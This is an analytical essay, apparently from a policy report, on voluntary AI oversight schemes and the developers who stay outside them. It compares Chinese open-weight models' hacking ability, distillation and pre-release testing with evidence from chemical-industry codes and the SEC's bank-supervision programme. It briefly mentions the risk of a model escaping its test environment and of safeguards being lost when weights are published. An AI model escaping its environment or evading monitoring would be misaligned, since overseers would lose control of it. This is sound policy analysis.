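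The institutes did not say whether Moonshot cooperated. Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights. If the institutes had found something alarming, they could have warned the public and asked Moonshot to wait, but they had no power to make it wait.

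Testing published weights cannot reveal how the developer behaved before publication. CAISI cannot examine a model that a Chinese company is still training or uses only internally. It also cannot check whether staff ignored warnings or whether thieves could reach the company's computers. A developer in CAISI's testing programme can at least show officials a model while there is still time to change it.

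### Why American rewards mean little to Chinese developers

Protection from American lawsuits matters to a company only if an American court could take its money. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at about $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when the company listed its shares in Hong Kong that January. But someone who won a judgment against Z.ai in the United States would have to find assets there or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. So *A* in the entry condition may be close to zero for Z.ai, despite its wealth.

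A Chinese company could not expect much goodwill in Washington either. In October 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A Chinese company that gave the National Security Agency an unreleased model to review would face many questions at home, so *d*, the cost of what inspectors may learn, would be very high.

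Chinese developers accept some duties at home. Rules that took effect in August 2023 required companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offered the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion. The rules cover services in China, so they offer little protection against someone abroad who downloads a model and misuses it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments that year, and the three Chinese companies that had signed them had published no framework by late 2025. This suggests that Chinese developers are willing to make commitments, but that outsiders have trouble telling whether they keep them.

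Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best example of a Chinese developer publicly restraining itself. On 14 August 2026, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

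The delay resembled the American review in form, but Z.ai chose the length and the testers, and it alone decided whether the results were good enough. Z.ai received no legal relief for the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking, and can keep that restriction as long as they like. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but those protect only the copies that Z.ai runs itself. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it. Two weeks of private testing is better than none, though the results in Fasano and colleagues' paper suggest that the testing did not produce strong safeguards.

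### How far behind the followers are

The risk from developers outside the schemes depends partly on how soon they match the frontier. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Comparing models from all countries, it also found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The most recent estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, covers only hacking.

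| Source | What it compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
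| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Other estimates fall in or near the same range. Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the Center for a New American Security put Chinese AI three to 12 months behind. The estimates differ because they cover different models and tests, so a change from four months to seven between two rows does not mean the gap is widening. UK AISI's figures are the best evidence of a trend because it measured both periods itself. It found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two newer models.

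The gap can look much smaller in test scores. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global (2026). On many older tests, the strongest models get almost everything right. In CAISI's data, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2. An average that included many mathematics tests would hide this difference in the ability to build attacks, which matters most to a security agency.

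Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can help a lagging developer catch up. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, The Decoder reported. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train GLM-5.2, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)).

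Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), one unnamed American official called it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the gap could widen again if American companies got better at policing their customers. It would also mean that a company that submits to no tests can acquire some of the abilities of a frontier model whose developer submits to every available test. The copy would lack the monitoring and filters that surround the original.

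### Small companies and laboratories without products

A start-up with 20 employees has little use for legal relief, and the fixed cost of joining takes up a larger share of its budget than of Google's. Small developers still join schemes that mainly require public promises. Cohere, Inflection, Magic and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, and Cohere and Magic published safety frameworks, which several larger signatories had not done. Cohere and Mistral also signed the EU code. Signing may reassure the customers of companies that sell AI to other businesses, which would make *r*, the reputational reward, larger for these companies than their size suggests.

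CAISI's 2024 and 2026 agreements for government testing are with five of the largest developers. A start-up could presumably ask for one, but a testing centre with limited staff would be sensible to examine the most capable models first.

Many rules exempt small developers by setting a threshold, often based on the computing power used to train a model. Ball points out that a fixed threshold covers more companies as the frontier advances, including smaller ones that may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were plainly at the frontier, but thresholds that lawmakers set before such models existed would not have covered them.

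Falling computing requirements make this worse. Ball put the yearly gain in efficiency at around 400 per cent. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by three quarters each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. That is below the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model is among the most capable. A small company could then build a model with today's most dangerous ability without triggering the presumption, though the Commission could still designate the model if it learned of the danger.

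Most start-ups build on somebody else's large model instead of training their own. If they use a closed model through its developer's service, the developer's monitoring covers them, so they are not really outside oversight. If they adapt an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody upstream can see what they do.

Well-funded laboratories with no product fit the theory least well. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised money in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion without selling anything. A laboratory with that much money isn't judgment-proof. But it has no customers who might misuse its models, so it has little use for a safe harbor covering misuse, and it has no corporate buyers to impress with a certificate. The EU's main duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market. CAISI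 cannot download the laboratory's model because the weights aren't published.

A laboratory that uses a model only internally could still do harm if thieves stole the model or if it misbehaved while staff were using it for research. Outsiders could not estimate these risks. This is partly why Ball favours regulating the company instead of the model, since rules for a company can cover its internal models.

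### Are the riskiest developers outside?

Ball argues that oversight should concentrate on the frontier because new and powerful abilities are most likely to appear there first, when society is least ready for them. Frontier developers are also few and easy to find. If that is right, opt-in oversight has recruited well, because the leading closed developers have joined most of the schemes. The test results support part of this argument. On 41 tasks, the best American models gained full control of the target program 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In July 2026, no open-weight model was as dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker as the strongest closed models.

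Leading developers may also influence those outside the schemes by example, as Ball expects. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and four months later Z.ai delayed releasing its own weights by two weeks for safety testing. The delay was short, and nobody outside Z.ai knows whether it was imitating Anthropic, but no Chinese developer had publicly delayed a release for safety testing before.

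The counterargument is that followers reach the same abilities within months and release them without controls. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. They found the same kind of ability in GLM-5.3 five months later. The followers' models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

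Which case is stronger depends on how much defenders achieve in the meantime. UK AISI calls the lag a preparation time, and Anthropic's partners used theirs to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Suppose 1,000 criminals a month try to use a new hacking ability. A closed model's safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, so ten get through. Six months later an open-weight model offers the same ability with no effective safeguards, but its attacks succeed only half as often, so 1,000 attempts with it do as much damage as 500 with the closed model. Defenders would need to have fixed 98 per cent of the weaknesses for the open-weight model to do no more harm than the closed one did. If the closed model's safeguards stop only 90 per cent of criminals, they would need to have fixed 80 per cent.

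After someone finds a flaw, every organisation that runs the software still has to install the fix. The numbers are invented, but defenders seem unlikely to reach 98 per cent in six months, and closed safeguards could easily do worse than 99 per cent. Even on the second set of figures, the follower is a serious source of risk.

A scheme can include the riskiest individual developers while most of the total risk remains outside it. If five frontier developers in a scheme each had an expected harm of $50 million a year, and 20 outsiders each had $20 million, the scheme would cover only 38 per cent of the total expected harm, even though every member was riskier than any outsider.

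That sum assumes that each developer's risk adds to the others', which is roughly true of accidents inside a company but mostly false of deliberate misuse. An attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards, so once GLM-5.3 is available, a second open-weight model of equal ability adds little risk. Each closed developer that joins an opt-in scheme makes some difference to the risk of theft or accidents, but the risk of misuse depends on the best model that anyone can download. Persuading 19 of the 20 outsiders to join would do little to reduce that risk if the twentieth kept publishing models as good as the rest.

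The evidence suggests that whether the riskiest developers are outside the schemes depends on the type of danger. For dangers that arise inside a company, such as theft of a very capable model or a model escaping its test environment, the riskiest developers are probably the American leaders. Most of them have joined schemes, although those schemes are weak. The main uncertainty is about laboratories without products. For misuse of abilities that models have had for several months, a large and probably growing part of the risk comes from open-weight developers, and the most capable of those in the tests above are Chinese. Adverse selection only partly describes their absence, since some of them could not have joined on the terms offered.

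Most of this evidence concerns hacking, where defenders can repair software in weeks or months. A six-month lag would give less protection in biology, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how much a would-be poisoner would learn from them.

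## Evidence from chemical and environmental programmes

Researchers cannot yet measure which kinds of companies join AI schemes, because few are eligible and no public record shows how dangerous each one is. Economists who study pollution have better data, because a 1986 American law made factories report their releases of more than 320 toxic chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, and economists have used them to compare companies that volunteered to pollute less with companies that did not.

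### Responsible Care

The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, responded in October 1989 by requiring its members to adopt more than 100 management practices. The code covered procedures and set no limits on pollution. Members graded themselves every year, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

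*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares members of Responsible Care with the rest of the chemical industry from 1987 to 1996, using a sample of about 1,500 firms and 3,606 plants. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox adjusted each plant's emissions for toxicity, size and type of product. Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, they gave more weight to those for which a smaller accidental spill triggers an emergency under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. Big plants also release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so for each narrow branch of the industry and each year they estimated how much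 a plant with a given number of workers would normally emit. A plant's relative emissions are the gap between that estimate and what it reported.

King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with what is normal for its size. Suppose a large plant and a small one make the same product and each emits 1,200 weighted units. If plants of the large one's size normally emit 1,500 and plants of the small one's size emit 400, the large plant is cleaner than expected and the small one emits three times the expected amount. King and Lenox put these differences on a common scale and averaged them across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight. They also scored each firm on whether it worked in dirty branches of the industry.

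Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, if they had high relative emissions, worked in dirty branches of the industry, were large, concentrated on chemicals or had names that business students recognised. Membership did not speed up improvement. In one statistical model, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other firms. In another, which compared each firm with its own earlier record, the difference was not significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Firms outside the code improved faster after 1990 than before, while members' pace did not change. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned critics' attention towards the companies that had not adopted it.

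The finding about who joined has several weaknesses. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have counted their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. In that case, the data would suggest adverse selection even if the firms joining were conscientious. The same problem arises when AI developers disclose their own incidents. The size estimates for some years also relied on a production figure that factories reported inconsistently. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger write in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

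A larger problem is that companies could not join Responsible Care without belonging to a trade association that lobbied against costly regulation, and many had joined the association before the code existed. Dirty firms gain more from that lobbying, so they might have belonged even if the code had offered them nothing. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Their study is good evidence that imposing a code on an existing association did not drive out the worst members, but weaker evidence that the code attracted them.

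### Leaders, laggards, loners and free riders

Responsible Care offered no formal legal protection, but Michael Lenox thinks companies expected some anyway. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) argues that a company facing a lawsuit could use its adherence to a common set of practices as evidence that it had not been negligent, even if it polluted more than normal. Lenox suggests that firms in the most polluting branches may have joined for this protection. This explanation is plausible but not established, because neither Lenox nor King asked companies about their motives or measured what membership was worth in court.

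As in the example with lax auditors, a little legal relief can be enough to make joining worthwhile when meeting the standard costs almost nothing. A company that joined Responsible Care without changing its practices paid little more than its dues. Lenox sorts companies into four types by whether they joined and whether they took real care.

| Type | Joins? | Takes real care? | In the chemical industry |
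| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | Yes | Yes | Large firms focused on chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont |
| Laggard | Yes | No | Dirtier firms from dirtier branches |
| Loner | No | Yes | Possibly small clean firms, or foreign ones under close scrutiny |
| Free rider | No | No | Small firms, or firms that make few chemicals |

Leaders put up with laggards because leaders have the most to lose if the programme collapses. Loners stay out because they have their own methods or because membership would harm their reputation. Lenox reports that some Wall Street analysts regarded Responsible Care members as overly conservative managers. As in Akerlof's used-car market, the presence of bad participants gives good ones a reason to leave.

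Lenox's evidence for loners is thinner than for the other types, but the category matters for AI because a list of signatories doesn't separate leaders from laggards among those who signed, or loners from free riders among those who didn't. Z.ai briefly acted as a loner when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

### Programmes that removed members

Lenox and Jennifer Nash also compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply. Lenox and Nash speculated that expulsion prevented adverse selection, but with only four programmes, many other differences between them could explain the result.

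Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the National Association of Chemical Distributors expelled three members in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. After voting in 1998 to require visits by outside auditors, it expelled nine more for refusing to comply. By April 2000 the auditors had made more than 120 visits and told three companies to fix problems and be checked again.

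Twelve companies left rather than be checked, while only three failed a visit. Much of the screening therefore seems to have happened before any auditor arrived, as screening theory would predict. But the low failure rate may partly reflect an easy test, since the visits only confirmed that management systems were in place. Responsible Care left outside verification optional, and about half of its members had gone through it by July 2000. The association maintained that it had never expelled anyone, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

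Distributors accepted tougher rules because their customers wanted them. Chemical manufacturers were already inspecting their distributors, as Responsible Care required, and one shared audit was less trouble than a separate one for every manufacturer. A distributor that left the association risked losing business. Commercial demand also encouraged firms to join the textile industry's optional code. About a third of the textile association's members took part, and they tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own. Clean firms may therefore have joined some programmes because buyers rewarded them, and expulsion may have mattered less than Lenox and Nash supposed.

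### Did membership make companies worse?

King and Lenox could not fully separate adverse selection from moral hazard, in which joining itself makes firms less careful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join and affect the outcome only through joining.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a parent company joins on behalf of all its plants. If local political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey helps persuade Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If plants drawn in this way pollute differently from similar plants outside the programme, membership is probably the cause. For companies with a single plant, the researchers relied on other predictors of membership, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association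 before the code existed.

Their first version covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted markedly more toxic air pollution per worker. The correction removed at least three-quarters of that difference, leaving a gap that was not statistically significant. The effect of membership could plausibly be anywhere from a 2 per cent fall in pollution to a 12 per cent rise. Most of the original gap therefore came from the kind of firm that belonged, which supports King and Lenox. Cleaner plants were more likely to slacken after joining, while some dirtier plants improved a little.

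Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later enlarged the panel to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and found a worse result for the programme. Members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining set a plant back by more than three years. This would be moral hazard as well as adverse selection.

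The size of the effect is uncertain because it changed so much between versions. The method also assumes that a company does not carry cleaner techniques from one of its plants to another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plants, the pressure in New Jersey would directly affect pollution in Louisiana, and the comparison would be misleading. However, neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average, and that result looks fairly secure.

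Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that after the 2000 study and some initial resistance, the industry introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining members. Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King reports that members then became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, though he is not a neutral judge of reforms that the 2000 study helped bring about.

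### When the government wants the dirty firms

The EPA ran its own voluntary programme, 33/50, from 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Their promises were not enforceable. The agency first invited the 509 companies with the largest releases, then smaller ones. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that it eventually invited 10,167 firms, of which 1,294 accepted. The firms that accepted produced 58.8 per cent of the relevant releases in 1990.

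Participation was 13 per cent, but risk coverage was 59 per cent. High coverage was possible because a few hundred companies produced most of the pollution and the EPA concentrated on them. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, in Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (1994), report that participation was up to 60 per cent among the companies the EPA approached first, and less than 15 per cent among those it approached later and with less effort. The early group were also the biggest polluters, so the EPA's extra effort may not explain the whole gap.

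Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, confirmed that large firms with the greatest total releases were the most likely to join. But in their 1994 article they reported that, in some circumstances, firms with high releases per dollar of sales were less likely to join, because changing their chemicals and processes would cost them more relative to their income.

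It is harder to say whether 33/50 reduced pollution. Between 1990 and 1996 participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3 per cent and non-participants by 42.9 per cent, but participants might have cut more anyway. An international treaty to protect the ozone layer was already phasing out two of the chemicals. The 1988 baseline also let companies count reductions from before the programme began, and releases had fallen by 16 per cent by 1990, nearly half of the first target. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that the programme had reduced pollution, but Innes and Sam report that the effect disappeared in a later analysis by Khanna and Martina Vidovic that allowed for the general trend.

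Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturers and their 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They modelled firms' decisions to join, their emissions, and the numbers of government inspections and enforcement actions. They concluded that the programme reduced pollution, that participants received lighter scrutiny afterwards, and that some had joined because they expected it. Officially, joining brought no such reward, and the EPA had described the programme as "enforcement neutral". The sample covers companies that published financial accounts, so small private firms are largely missing.

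Arora and Cason had looked for favourable treatment and found little. Of the 23 companies fined under one toxic-chemicals law in 1993, eight belonged to 33/50, and those eight paid the highest fines. But large companies tend to pay large fines, and one year of penalties under one law does not show how often inspectors visited. Innes and Sam's seven years of inspection data are better evidence. If Innes and Sam are right, companies responded to regulatory relief that nobody had promised them, much as AI developers now seem to respond to officials' goodwill.

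The EPA wanted heavy polluters to join, because they had the most pollution to cut, so it would be misleading to call this adverse selection. Responsible Care, by contrast, worked as a badge, and dirty members made the badge less informative. Likewise, CAISI should be pleased if the developer of a dangerous AI model volunteers for testing, but customers who take a signature on the White House accord as a sign of safety would have reason to worry if that developer signed.

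### Small confessions

Since 1995 the EPA has also reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that meets all the conditions can avoid the part of the fine based on the seriousness of the offence, but the agency may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat offences and violations that caused serious harm do not qualify. States offer their own incentives, starting at modest penalty reductions, according to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*.

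Research on the policy has found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, which suggests that they withheld serious ones. Yet it has also found that companies that disclosed violations later complied with the law better than comparable companies that did not.

Companies that disclose violations to the EPA can be better than those that don't, even if the violations they disclose are minor. Suppose a careful factory has ten paperwork errors, and a careless one has ten paperwork errors and two illegal discharges. The careful factory audits itself and reports the errors it finds, while the careless one never looks. The EPA then receives only minor disclosures, all from the better company. The rules further skew disclosures towards minor violations by excluding the worst ones from the penalty discount.

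Companies may instead have disclosed minor violations to earn regulators' trust. Regulators did shift their attention away from companies that had disclosed, and an agency that inspects less will find fewer violations. However, those companies' environmental performance also improved, which a drop in inspections would not explain as easily.

A reward for self-reporting would probably be useful for identifying AI developers that look for faults, but it would be a poor way to learn about the worst faults. A developer that discovers its model helped someone attack a hospital has far more to lose from disclosure than a factory that filed a form late, and a reduced fine would not offset the cost of the lawsuits.

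### What carries over to AI

Entry screening, in which a scheme turns away applicants with bad records, works poorly for AI oversight. The American workplace-safety agency exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Program from routine inspections, but only if they have thorough safety management and low injury rates. Factories have enough injuries for these rates to be informative. Serious AI accidents are too rare for that, so an agency would have to screen developers on their written procedures, which careless companies can also produce. Screening also makes sense only for schemes that offer public recognition or regulatory relief. A testing programme that turned away risky developers would exclude the ones it most needs to test.

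Outside verification is easier to carry over to AI because it needs only a competent auditor with access, but its value depends heavily on what the auditor checks. Nash describes two kinds of audit for chemical distributors. One confirms that a company has a documented procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. The other, which a group of 18 manufacturers pays for, describes how workers actually unload them. The equivalents for an AI developer would be reading its policy on protecting model weights and trying to steal the weights. Business customers that depend on a developer could pay for the second kind, as the manufacturers do, though they would probably care more about their own data than about harm to strangers.

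Expulsion is harder to use in a small industry. The distributors' association could drop a dozen members, whose names it kept secret, and still represent its trade. If the six members of the September accord expelled one, the expulsion would be public, and the scheme might immediately lose a large share of its risk coverage. Expulsion would therefore be a harsher punishment, but members would be more reluctant to impose it.

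The need for a credible threat of regulation is the lesson that applies best to AI, and the most similar case, nuclear power, depended on such a threat. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, and no agency can yet order a laboratory to close in the same way, though American officials can put pressure on companies within their reach by other means.

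The nuclear example rests on one scholar's judgement because concentrated industries offer few comparisons. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that companies in such industries typically join programmes at about the same time, which leaves few outsiders to compare them with. AI has the same problem. If six of ten eligible developers joined a scheme for reasons unrelated to risk, the six would still include the three most dangerous developers one time in six, so seeing all three join would be weak evidence that risk affected who joined. Even with about 1,500 firms, King and Lenox's models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement.

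The lack of an emissions register is an even greater obstacle than the small number of firms. King and Lenox note that they studied one of the most measured industries, in a country with elaborate rules on public reporting, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. Every finding about voluntary programmes in this literature, including theirs, depends on data that companies were required to report.

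The register also changed companies' behaviour. When the first figures came out, Monsanto discovered that it was one of the country's largest polluters and pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90 per cent by the end of 1992, although it was breaking no environmental standard. Activists then named firms in a full-page newspaper advertisement, and some of those firms went to the EPA with their own pledges. The EPA put the cost of reporting at $4,000 per chemical, and the industry put it at $7,000. The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Union's duty to report serious incidents, but those reports go to regulators, and a careless laboratory has nothing to report until it has a serious incident.

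## Evidence from finance

From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered investment banks a lighter capital rule if they accepted supervision that no law required. This is a closer precedent for a bargain between a government and AI developers than Responsible Care, which gave its members no formal relief, or 33/50, in which the EPA promised none. Five of the biggest investment banks joined the SEC's scheme, called the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. By the end of September 2008, one had filed for bankruptcy, two had agreed to sell themselves to rivals, and the other two had moved to a different regulator.

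### What the banks gave and what they got

The SEC already regulated broker-dealers, the companies within each banking group that trade securities for customers and for themselves. It had no explicit power over their parent companies or many of their sister companies, although trouble there could spread to the broker-dealers. For example, a struggling parent might drain money from its broker-dealer.

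A broker-dealer must hold a cushion of capital, which it calculates after subtracting an allowance, called a haircut, for losses its investments might suffer. The SEC normally sets haircuts as fixed percentages. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let a participating broker-dealer use its own mathematical models instead. The firm would typically estimate the loss that its holdings should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, and multiply that by at least three.

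A bank that holds $10 billion of bonds with a standard haircut of 6 per cent must deduct $600 million. If its model estimates a ten-day loss of $100 million, it instead deducts three times that, or $300 million, and can use the $300 million difference to support more trading. The SEC expected members' haircuts to fall substantially.

The other benefit was compliance with European Union law, which required the local affiliates of American broker-dealers to show that a regulator supervised their whole group. Without such supervision, they might face extra capital charges or have to set up a separate European holding company. The SEC designed its programme to meet this requirement. Auditors later concluded that the banks had joined for both benefits.

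In return, the parent company reported its finances and risks to the SEC every month, set up group-wide risk controls, and let examiners inspect its books and those of its unregulated affiliates. It calculated its capital under the international Basel standards for banks, and had to warn the SEC if the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was likely to fall below 10 per cent. It also had to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans.

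Firms that were likely to join influenced these terms. After banks and their trade bodies commented on the draft, the SEC dropped a plan to phase in the models over at least 18 months. It also let members apply to use models for securities with no ready market, which they would otherwise have had to deduct in full. It set one warning level, $5 billion of capital before haircuts, based partly on how much the most likely applicants already held.

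Between December 2004 and November 2005 the SEC approved Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns to use the new capital method. Citigroup and JP Morgan also won approval, but the US Federal Reserve already supervised them.

About 25 people ran the programme. If the staff found a problem, they could raise it with the bank's managers, attach conditions to the broker-dealer's exemption or ask the SEC's commissioners to revoke it. A bank that lost its exemption would return to the standard haircuts, but the SEC could then no longer monitor the rest of the group. A bank could also leave the programme by giving 45 days' notice.

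### Bear Stearns

In the second week of March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Lenders stopped lending to it, even against high-quality collateral. On Friday 14 March it needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on Sunday JP Morgan agreed to buy it.

At Senator Charles Grassley's request, the SEC Office of Inspector General investigated the agency's supervision and published *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), written with the help of Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland. According to Bear Stearns' own figures, it had met the programme's capital and liquidity standards throughout. In early March 2008 it held as much as $21 billion in cash and easily sold assets, more than four times the $5 billion that the SEC required. But the SEC's test assumed that a bank could always borrow against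 good collateral. Bear Stearns had stopped relying on that assumption in late 2006, when it began arranging guaranteed credit in advance.

The staff had also seen many of the bank's weaknesses. They knew before Bear Stearns joined that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its own internal limits, but they made no effort to restrict them. They knew it had borrowed heavily. Its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so a 3 per cent fall in their value would have wiped out almost all of it. Its risk managers lacked staff and mortgage expertise, and they sat beside the traders whose risks they were supposed to check. Kyle concluded that the bank had still not finished reviewing its mortgage models when it collapsed.

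In 2006 the staff discussed problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary that closely resembled the later crisis in subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). Kyle found no sign that the staff had pressed the bank to plan for a collapse of that market or to hold fewer of the loans.

Some of the failures were simpler. The SEC approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. Bear Stearns won approval before the inspectors had sent it their formal list of deficiencies. Staff also let banks' internal auditors do work that the rule reserved for outside auditors. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved inspections of the parent companies to the division that ran the programme, which completed none in the next 18 months.

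The division called the audit fundamentally flawed. It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or anyone at Bear Stearns about critical points, that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff, and that much of the evidence came from informal notes. The Inspector General replied that the auditors had spoken with the division's managers every week, and that the division had left two sets of written questions unanswered. The division nevertheless accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. It acknowledged that it knew inspections were incomplete when it recommended approval, but said it had discussed the problems with the banks and was comfortable with their answers.

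The division's best argument was that the same standards failed elsewhere. It compared the programme to a ten-foot levee hit by a fifteen-foot storm surge, where international rules required only eight feet. Banks under compulsory supervision also failed that year. The auditors did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, so their findings show that supervision was poor but not whether better supervision would have saved the bank.

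### Did the relief raise leverage?

In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the programme, blamed the banks' losses on too little capital and too few limits on debt. He argued that the 2004 rule had exempted members from an earlier requirement that broker-dealers keep their debts below 12 times their capital.

The SEC's staff answered that the limit belonged to one of two permitted methods of calculating minimum capital, and that the five banks' broker-dealers used the other, which dates from 1975 and bases the minimum on how much customers owe the firm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, supported the staff on this point. Its *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009) reported that neither the broker-dealers nor their parent companies faced an explicit cap on total leverage before or after the programme began.

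GAO also calculated the ratio of assets to equity at four of the five banks, leaving out Bear Stearns.

| Ratio of assets to equity at year-end | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
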